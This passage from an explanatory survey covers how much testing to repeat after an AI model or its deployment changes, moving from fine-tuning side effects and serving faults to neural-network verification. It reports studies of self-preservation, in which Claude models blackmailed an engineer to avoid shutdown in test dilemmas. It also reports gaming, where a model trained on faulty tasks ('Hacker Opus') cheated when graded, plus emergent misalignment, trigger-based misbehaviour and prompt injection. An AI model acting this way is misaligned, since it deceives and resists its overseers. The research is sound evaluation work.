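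Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Reuse*, measured both the intended and unintended effects of 24 updates to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each update was meant to improve one of three skills: answering finance questions, writing database queries in SQL, or calling software functions. The researchers compared each updated model with a control that had the same starting point, random seed, amount of data and computing budget, but differed in one training choice. To detect side effects, they also ran IFEval, a test of 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check.

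Only 11 of the 24 updates improved the skill they were aimed at. IFEval has two measures, the share of prompts in which the model follows every instruction and the share of individual instructions it follows. Only 3 of those 11 updates improved both. A standard round of fine-tuning on SQL raised the SQL test score by 2.25 points, or nine more correct queries out of 400. A developer who rechecked only SQL would have missed the drops of 22.7 points on the prompt measure, or 123 of the 541 prompts, and 18.7 points on the instruction measure.

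Side effects can also be good. One finance update raised the score on finance questions by 0.35 points and the prompt measure by 13.3 points. In 19 of the 24 updates, the prompt measure changed more than the score for the target skill. Many of the changes are small enough that they may be noise, since Li and colleagues used one seed per update and a single SQL query is worth a quarter of a point. However, a loss of 123 prompts is far too large to be noise.

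Li and colleagues tested whether a developer could predict an update's effect from a short trial. They used a separate set of 24 updates, running each for part of its training budget and then in full. With 5% of the budget, the trial showed the right direction of change in the target skill in 15 cases, which is not much better than guessing. With 20%, it did so in 20 cases. These figures cover only the skill the developer was already watching.

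Even two tests of the same skill can give conflicting results for an update. Abbassi and colleagues compared six pairs of models on two sets of Python tasks. HumanEval+ has 164 short algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks closer to everyday software work. Each model attempted every task ten times. Their table gives the changes in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the second model did worse. Merging combines the weights of several models into one.

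| Update | Correct code, HumanEval+ | Correct code, BigCodeBench | Valid syntax, HumanEval+ | Valid syntax, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | +2.0 | +3.4 | −12.9 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin | +14.9 | +9.3 | −1.0 | −3.4 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | −18.7 | +6.7 | −9.0 | −30.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with coding models | +26.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
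| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | +4.2 | −12.2 | −0.1 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | +3.5 | +11.4 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

Merging CodeLlama with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, made it much worse at algorithmic problems and better at everyday tasks. The move to GPT-4o had the opposite effect, partly because the newer model left out far more of the imports and declarations that a program needs. These omissions rose by 51.6 points on BigCodeBench. Training on the same Kotlin exercises reduced valid syntax on HumanEval+ by 12.9 points for CodeLlama but only 1.0 for DeepSeek-Coder.

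Readability was more stable, with no measure moving by more than 3.6 points in any comparison. If that pattern held for other models, a developer could check readability less often. But Abbassi and colleagues found the pattern by running all the tests, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Emergent misalignment

A developer who fine-tunes a model on SQL might think to check whether it still follows instructions, but some side effects are much harder to foresee. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers included suggestions to use violence to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

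*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the misalignment rates from the original study, which were 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. As a control in that study, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Because the two datasets contained the same code, an evaluator could not have identified the dangerous one from the number of examples or the subject.

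Domingues and colleagues have since measured the effect across eight open models and thirteen datasets, fine-tuning every model once on every dataset. They used LoRA with the same settings throughout. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and for each dataset they left out items from the subject of the training. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, its shift is

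*(r′ − r) / (1 − r).*

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer is now bad. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
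| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The same data and training recipe moved one model more than halfway to the worst possible score and barely changed another. Size does not explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter model ranked second and the 4-billion-parameter model ranked fifth. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because it also got worse at ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the exact figures could differ on a repeat.

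LoRA changed weights in all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, yet the rate of bad behaviour only rose from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's unusual design may be the reason. In 48 of the layers, a different mechanism replaces full attention, and LoRA did not alter that mechanism. If they are right, the effect depended on which weights changed within each layer, and a count of altered layers or parameters would not show this.

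They also trained control models for twelve of the thirteen datasets, using the same prompts but with good answers instead of bad ones. The shift in these models was close to zero. This is evidence against the idea that all fine-tuning makes a model misbehave, although answers checked for good conduct are a weaker test of that idea than ordinary business data would be.

A developer who asked only a few broad questions after each update could miss changes in specific behaviours. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, Betley's eight questions tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at revealing which behaviours had changed. For the insecure-code dataset, the misalignment rate on the eight questions averaged 0.00 across the models, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions,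 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

#### Why the effect is so broad

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general persona that the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of activation directions shared by training data from four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the weight updates instead cut it only to 26.6%. Adding the directions to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

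On this account, a model uses some of the same internal machinery for unrelated topics, so a change made on one topic can affect others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in partly the same directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. A model's activations on an evaluation prompt before the fine-tuning could also help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which is a start on identifying affected items in advance. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and Domingues and colleagues point out that the rival explanations are hard to compare because they rest on different models and data.

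### Traits that pass through random numbers

Sometimes reading all of the new training data would not reveal how it will affect the model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an example that they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then often named the same animal when asked for its favourite.

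The effect is fragile, at least in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals and 10,000 number lists per dataset. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of their Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, 1.0% did with a rank-2 change, 50.4% with rank 32 and 22.0% with rank 256. When they fine-tuned all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. Using a higher rank or changing more weights therefore did not reliably produce a larger side effect.

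The result also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% came from a test that used the training prompt, a line identifying the model as Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%. Another student was trained with a line identifying it as ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that line and in 0.9% with the Qwen line. An evaluator who tested this student only with the Qwen line would have concluded that it almost never mentioned wolves.

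Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the words that appeared in both training and testing. For students that preferred cats or eagles, applying the weight change only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference. The effect is therefore local in a sense, but to particular tokens in the prompt, and the researchers needed dozens of combinations of prompts and ranks to find this. Cloud and colleagues also observed subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but whether LoRA is responsible there is unknown because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

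### Changes that stay narrow

Fine-tuning can also have less effect than its developers want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional test dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

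The old audit results were still roughly right, which is good news for an evaluator, but the test had become less useful. It had been a proxy for a wide class of bad behaviour, and after the training it mostly measured whether the model had learned to handle that kind of scenario.

A smaller dataset of conversations had a broader effect. In each one, a user asks for advice about their own ethical dilemma, so the assistant never has to act. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from the test-like data, which took about 85 million. The model also did better on an older version of the broad audit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19 times as common.

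Training that rewards bad behaviour can also have a narrow effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a Claude model on the worst tasks they could find. Many were faulty or impossible, so cheating was often the way to succeed. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the regular model on ordinary requests. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, except when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

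In that case, whether the damage appeared depended on whether the task was graded, not on its subject, so a suite of ordinary conversations would have shown no damage. Domingues and colleagues mention a related risk that some methods for preventing emergent misalignment leave a model that passes standard evaluations and misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

Earlier training can also move the boundary. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models were fine-tuned on identical data about their cheese preferences. One had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences through pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them through affordability. The first became more pro-American on policy questions, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art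 and fashion.

So behaviour often does change only locally, but for incremental evaluation, an evaluator also has to know which part will change before deciding what to skip. In all of these experiments, the researchers found the boundary of the change by testing on both sides of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will affect its models' alignment.

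### Guarantees when the training data changes

When an update consists of retraining on slightly different data, one can sometimes use learning theory to prove in advance that no small change to the data will have a large effect, whichever examples change.

**Algorithmic stability** is the simplest guarantee of this kind. Training algorithms are designed to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. An algorithm has uniform stability β if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most β. Replacing k examples therefore changes the loss by at most kβ.

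Suppose a simple model predicts a film's rating, between 0 and 1, as the mean of n earlier ratings, and the loss is the squared error. Replacing one rating moves the mean by at most 1/n and the loss by at most 2/n. With a million ratings, replacing 1,000 of them changes the loss on any input by at most 0.002. An evaluator could reuse the old result without new tests by widening its margin of error by 0.002.

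Similar proofs exist for some other simple models, mainly those whose training problem has a single best solution that the algorithm is guaranteed to approach. Training a large neural network comes with no such guarantee, and small differences can grow from one training step to the next. The general bounds also grow with the number of steps until they are of little use. Even if the loss is stable, an answer close to the line between pass and fail can still flip.

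**Differential privacy** is a stronger guarantee that does apply to neural networks, provided that developers train them in a special way. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to limit what published results can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Let A be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one example. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible trained models,

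*P[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ T].*

T can be the set of all models that would fail an evaluation. Changing one training example and retraining can then multiply the probability of a failing verdict by at most e^ε. The same bound holds for any other verdict, as long as the evaluation doesn't itself use the changed data. Changing k examples can multiply the probability by at most e^(kε), because the examples can be changed one at a time and each change contributes a factor of at most e^ε.

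With ε = 1, this factor is 2.7 for one changed example and about 22,000 for ten. Suppose the probability of failure was 1 in 1,000 before the change. After one changed example, it is at most 2.7 in 1,000. After six, the bound is 40%, and after seven it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. With a smaller ε, the bound stays useful for more changed examples. If ε were 0.01, the factor would be 2.7 for the email provider that adds 100 messages to its spam filter's training data.

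To get such a guarantee, developers usually limit how much any single example can influence each training step, then add random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise, which tends to worsen the model. The usual methods also add a small probability δ to the bound, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker. This term also grows quickly with the number of examples. With ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, it reaches about 8 percentage points for ten examples.

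The bound is also hard to apply because it concerns the probability of a verdict over the randomness of training, and a developer usually trains only once. One passing model is weak evidence that nearly every run would have produced one. As with rare failures in conversations, supporting a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Each of these runs means training a model again, which is far more expensive than evaluating the new one.

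This kind of guarantee is unworkable for fine-tuning. Covering all 6,000 of Betley's insecure-code examples with a factor of 2.7 would require ε to be about 0.00017. A guarantee that tight would also limit changes the developer wants, such as the model learning the new task. If 1% of training runs without the new data would produce a model that passes a test of the new skill, at most 2.7% of runs with the data could.

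## What must be rechecked when only the deployment context changes?

Changing one weight can affect nearly every test, but changing the deployment context leaves the weights alone. Much of that context is ordinary software, such as search functions, calculators and filters. Programmers have worked for decades on choosing which tests to rerun after editing such software.

### Test selection in ordinary software

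Regression testing means rerunning a program's existing tests after an edit to find anything the edit broke. Regression test selection reruns only some of them. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) uses a control flow graph, which has a node for each statement and a link wherever one statement can directly follow another. The method records which links each test follows when run on the old version. After an edit, it builds the new version's graph and walks through both graphs together from the start. Wherever a link leads to different statements in the two versions, it selects every test that followed that link in the old version.

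One of their examples is a short function that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. An edit adds a statement to the branch for errors and mistakenly deletes one from the branch for valid numbers. The method selects the second and third tests. It skips the empty file, because that run never enters either branch.

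A selection method is **safe** if it selects every existing test that can reveal a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold proved that theirs is safe as long as everything else that might influence the program stays the same. A test that executes the same statements in the same order under the same conditions must give the same output, so it doesn't need to be rerun. If the conditions can vary, neither their method nor any other they reviewed is safe. The guarantee also covers only existing tests, and finding where a change calls for new ones is a separate problem.

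The savings depend heavily on the program. On seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, the method selected 55.6% of the tests on average, and 93.6% for one of the programs. On a 49,316-line part of an internet game, with 1,035 tests and five real later versions, it selected only 4.8%. Even including the estimated analysis time, it cut testing time by 82% to 93%. The game's structure probably helped, because its main loop passes each command to a separate routine, so a test of one command runs little of the code for the others.

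Picking just one test for each changed piece of code would save more, but it could easily miss a fault. In one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests ran changed code and only 3 of those revealed the fault, so one chosen at random would have had a 0.064% chance of finding it.

Ekstazi, a later tool for Java, works at a coarser level. It records which files each test uses and reruns the test if any of them has changed. It selects more tests than earlier tools but takes less time overall. On 615 revisions of 32 open-source projects, it cut total testing time by 32% on average, and 54% for the longer-running suites. *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (Vasic, Parvez and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to Microsoft's .NET platform and cut testing time by 43.70% on open-source projects and 65.26% on a project at Microsoft. Like self-adjusting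 computation, these tools keep a record of what depends on what, but they repeat whole tests instead of single function calls.

**Predictive test selection** saves more by giving up the guarantee. A program learns from past results which tests are likely to fail after a given change, and engineers run only those. A system Facebook used in production halved the cost of testing code changes while still catching over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often fails several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it.

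This approach needs a long history of changes and failures. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that a test's past failure rate is an effective guide by itself but can't identify tests that newly fail. This is a serious gap for AI evaluations, because the most important result in the suite may be the first failure of a safety test that every earlier version passed.

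### A deployed AI system as a graph

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions, and evaluates it with 1,000 tests. The system has six components. A prompt template combines the customer's question with the system prompt and descriptions of the available tools. A retrieval index supplies the five most relevant help pages. The model reads all this text and may call tools, such as one that calculates shipping costs, before it answers. An output filter blocks unsuitable answers, and logging code records each step.

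An evaluator with a full log of every test can often tell whether a change matters without running the model. The model's behaviour on a test can change only if the text it reads or the serving conditions change. So the evaluator can rebuild that text with the new component and compare it with the stored version.

Tracking dependencies inside the model is much less useful. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) applied an Ekstazi-style selector to 48 updates of a system made of learned modules. When the selector tracked source code, it selected no tests, because retraining a module left its training code unchanged. Accepting the updates on that basis was unsafe in half of the cases. The selector chose every test when it tracked the weight files instead.

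#### A fix inside a tool

The shop corrects a rounding error in its shipping calculator, which the model called in 30 of the 1,000 tests. The fix can't affect the other 970, because it reaches the model only through the calculator's results. The evaluator can resend the logged calls from the 30 tests to the corrected calculator. If the results are unchanged in 22 tests, only the other eight need new model runs, and each can start from the first result that differs.

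All of this requires a log of each call's inputs and result. Replaying calls works less well for tools that read the clock, search the live web or alter a database, since they can return a different result even when nobody has edited them.

Editing a tool's description has a much wider effect than editing its code. The template puts the description in every prompt, and the model uses it to work out what the tool does and when to call it. A new description can therefore affect all 1,000 tests, including those in which the model previously did not call the tool.

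#### One new document

Next, the shop adds a help page about returning batteries. The page can affect a test only if the search step retrieves it. If the search scores each page separately, the evaluator can calculate the new page's score for every logged query and compare it with the previous fifth-best score. If the page enters the top five in 12 tests, the evaluator reruns those 12.

With some search methods, a page's score depends on the other pages in the collection. Common keyword methods give more weight to words that are rare across the collection, so adding a page slightly changes the other pages' scores and can reverse the order of two pages with nearly equal scores. Repeating all 1,000 searches and comparing the retrieved text avoids this problem and takes far less compute than running the model 1,000 times.

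The number of affected tests is a poor guide to how serious the change is. A retrieved page may contain hidden instructions that the model follows, an attack known as prompt injection. Such a page could ruin 12 answers and leave the other 988 unchanged. It's also possible that none of the 1,000 tests mentions batteries. A safe method would then correctly select no tests, and the new page would go live without any test of how the assistant uses it.

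#### One more sentence in the system prompt

Finally, the shop adds a sentence to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Every test includes that sentence, so a safe method has to select all 1,000. Most answers may well remain correct, but the dependency graph doesn't show which ones.

Reusing stored activations saves little computation here. A language model's activations for each token depend on the tokens before it, and the system prompt comes before the customer's question. The new sentence therefore invalidates the stored activations for the question and everything after it.

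Developers can limit the effect of such edits by splitting the prompt into parts that are included only when needed. If the template includes the refund rules only when a customer asks for a refund, a change to those rules affects only the tests with refund requests. This gives the prompt some of the structure that made test selection work so well for the internet game.

Changes to components that run after the model take the least work to recheck. The evaluator can run the stored answers through a new output filter and regrade only the ones it changes, as long as the filter never sends an answer back to the model to retry. A change to the logging code should not affect any answers, but a mistake in it could corrupt the records that later selections rely on.

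### What context changes have done in practice

Small prompt edits can have large effects, so rerunning every test may be worthwhile even when only one sentence has changed. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and separators, could move the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. Strict graders are part of the reason for such swings. In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried twelve prompt templates on seven models and found much smaller differences between templates when another model graded the answers than when a rigid matching rule did. But the model's behaviour can also change. When Nief and colleagues removed a one-line system prompt, their model mentioned wolves far less often.

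In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the model. The update was live for 16 hours and gave Grok outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

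A few tests on almost any subject might have revealed the May problem, but the change bypassed the review that could have triggered them. The July instructions were most dangerous when the original post was extreme, so even if xAI had rerun a full suite of polite questions, the results might have shown little difference. In both cases, automatically comparing the text reaching the live model with the text used in the last evaluation would at least have shown that something had changed.

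An agent's scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause was in the scaffold. If no test in a suite includes such a pause, a safe selection method can skip the whole suite without breaking its guarantee.

#### Three serving faults at Anthropic

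Faults in the serving software are harder to trace because the prompt and the weights can stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

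A separate misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault was in the step that picks the next token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different answers for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on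 debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. At first, the routing error would have been almost impossible to see in an average score because it affected only 0.8% of requests. If it lowered the pass rate on those requests by 10 percentage points, the overall score would fall by 0.08 points, well within the standard error of about 1.3 points for 1,000 tests with an 80% pass rate.

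Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. Continuous testing costs more than testing after selected changes, but it doesn't rely on anyone recognising which changes matter. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with what looked like a standard change to its servers.

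### Why unchanged weights can give different answers

The same model can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing is faulty. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If results are rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models do many sums like this, and the rounding errors are larger when numbers are stored with fewer digits.

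Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, split up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the system. Willison (2025) quotes research from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changes in load, which change the batch size, as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers. A common theory had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work.

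A rounding difference changes the text only when two candidate tokens are almost tied, but it can then have a large effect on the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them under a realistic load. The two answers to a request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

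Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how much this affects a benchmark by giving two models the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, under three levels of load. The weights and prompts stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable token.

| Model | Problems with different text | Problems with a different final answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
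|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

The average scores hardly changed, but a developer who tested an old prompt at a quiet time and a new one at a busy time could find 33 answers that changed for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

This variation breaks the condition that makes test selection safe. Some of the 970 tests that never call the shipping calculator might give different results in a rerun, even though the fix doesn't affect them. An average score is still mostly reliable, because the old results are a fair sample of the system's behaviour as long as the load is similar. But individual regressions are much harder to identify, because the evaluator can't tell from a single pair of runs whether the update or the load changed an answer.

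### The cost of deterministic inference

Engineers can remove the effect of load by making the kernels batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch or on its position among them. Engineers usually achieve this by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, which prevents the chip from using its fastest methods.

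The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a mode that works this way. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling ten ordinary requests generated 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415.

Newer methods add less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens normally, then, only for requests that need determinism, recheck the tokens in groups of a fixed size and redo any that differ. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed. In tests on two Qwen models in batches of four, this added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's response times, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled them.

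Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels but fix in advance the values that determine which kernel runs. On the two models in the table, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Its accuracy on GSM8K did not differ significantly from that of SGLang's deterministic mode. An overhead of 17% is small for an evaluator who can then skip 970 of 1,000 tests.

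Determinism supports reusing results only when the model, serving software, hardware arrangement and tuned settings stay the same, because otherwise the outputs may not match. In Xin and colleagues' system, the settings for light load added numbers in a different order from the settings for heavy load, so the two could produce different text. After a move to a new version of the serving software or a different type of chip, the evaluator can't assume that the old answers still hold. And if a developer tests in deterministic mode but serves customers in normal mode, the customers will get some answers that the tests didn't produce.

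### A frozen suite with a list of triggers

Alternatively, developers can decide in advance which changes call for which tests, without tracing dependencies. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* does this for products such as an assistant in clinical research software. Its frozen suite combines tests of factual accuracy, refusals, privacy and bias with cases that have failed before. The suite is rerun after changes to the model, prompt templates or retrieval ranking, and after a major update to the documents. New answers pass if they meet the same requirements as the old ones, so harmless differences in wording don't cause failures.

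The framework also suggests matching testing to the size of the change. A new provider or a wider purpose for the product might require the full suite and new attempts to break the system, while a minor prompt tweak might need only part of the suite and some monitoring. But it is hard to know beforehand which tweaks are minor, as Anthropic found with its brevity instruction.

The list of triggers also omits tool descriptions, serving software and request routing, so none of Anthropic's three serving faults would have triggered the suite. A single new document with hidden instructions wouldn't trigger it either, because only major updates to the documents count. The framework does recommend periodically rerunning selected tests on the live system, which might catch some of these problems later.

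A compact suite also provides weak evidence about rare failures. Even a perfect result on 200 independent cases is compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. Fixed cases make versions easier to compare, but new kinds of failure go unnoticed until someone adds a case for them. For this reason, the framework recommends turning each successful attack into a new test. It sets no pass marks, and nobody had tried it across several organisations when it came out in January 2026, so there is no measurement of how many harmful changes it would catch.

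## Can a proof about a neural network be reused after its weights change?

A certificate proves that a property holds for every input in a region, but only for one exact set of weights. If a developer compresses or fine-tunes the network, the certificate no longer applies, even if the new version behaves almost identically. Engineers who verify ordinary programs already reuse old proofs on an industrial scale. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that reuse is harder for neural networks, where an update typically changes weights in several layers.

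### Branch and bound

Many verifiers work on networks that use the ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Here is a network with two such units, adapted from an example by Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*:

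*f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x)*

Suppose the developer wants a certificate that the output is never above 12 when x is between −5 and 3. There are infinitely many such inputs, so the verifier calculates with ranges. The first unit's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 10, so their sum is at most 13. This is the bounding step. Here the bound is too high to prove the property because it allows both units to reach their maximum at the same x, which is impossible.

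The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, according to whether the first unit is on or off. If it is on, x is at least 0, the second unit's output is 0, and the total is at most 3. If it is off, the total is −2x, which is at most 10. Both bounds are below 12, so the property holds. **Branch and bound** means repeating the bounding and splitting until no case is undecided. Sometimes a failed bounding step produces an input that seems to break the property. The verifier runs the network on that input, and if the violation is real, the search ends with a counterexample.

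A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations because many units stay on, or stay off, across the whole region, and because one bounding step can settle a large group of combinations at once. But they can't always do this. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody has found one. The algorithms for 3-SAT from October 2026 are faster than exponential, but they don't settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

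Reusing old proofs doesn't remove this worst-case difficulty. Suppose a verifier could always handle a change to one weight in polynomial time. It could then start from a network whose weights are all zero, where the property is trivial to check, and put in the real weights one at a time. That would verify any network from scratch in polynomial time. So no reuse method is known to be fast in the worst case, and the methods below have to be judged by how they perform on real networks and updates.

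### IVAN: reusing the old proof's case splits

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that stores a **specification tree** recording how the verifier divided up the problem for the old network. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases that the bounding step proved. The tree lists which units the verifier split on, so it makes sense for any network with the same arrangement of units, whatever the weights.

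Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, four ReLU units and the property that the output is never below −14. In the first bounding step, the verifier can show only that the output is at least −21. It has to split four times, which gives a tree with nine nodes, five of them leaves. Starting again after a small change to the weights produces the same tree and takes nine bounding steps. IVAN reduces this in three ways:

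- **Reuse.** The verifier goes straight to the five leaves of the old tree and bounds each one with the new weights. In the example it proves all five, so it needs five steps and no splits. If it fails to prove a leaf, it splits that leaf further.
- **Reordering.** Some splits in the old proof hardly helped. IVAN scores each split by how much it raised the lower bound in whichever half improved less, and averages the scores for each unit. It then mixes these averages with the verifier's usual guess about which unit to split next. If the verifier starts from the root with the new order, the example takes five bounding steps and two splits.
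- **Pruning.** To combine the two ideas, IVAN deletes the splits that helped least from the old tree. Where it deletes a split, it keeps the half whose bound was closer to the bound before the split and discards everything below the other half. In the example, the very first split goes. The remaining tree has three leaves, and the verifier proves the property in three steps.

Throwing away parts of a proof can't lead to a false certificate, because the leaves of any such tree, pruned or not, together cover every possible input, and the verifier must prove each leaf again for the new weights. A badly chosen tree can only make verification slower.

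Reusing the same tree alone saves just under half of the bounding steps. It skips the steps at the splits, but the leaves must still be bounded, and a tree in which every split makes two branches has one more leaf than it has splits. Saving more requires a smaller tree.

#### How much time IVAN saves

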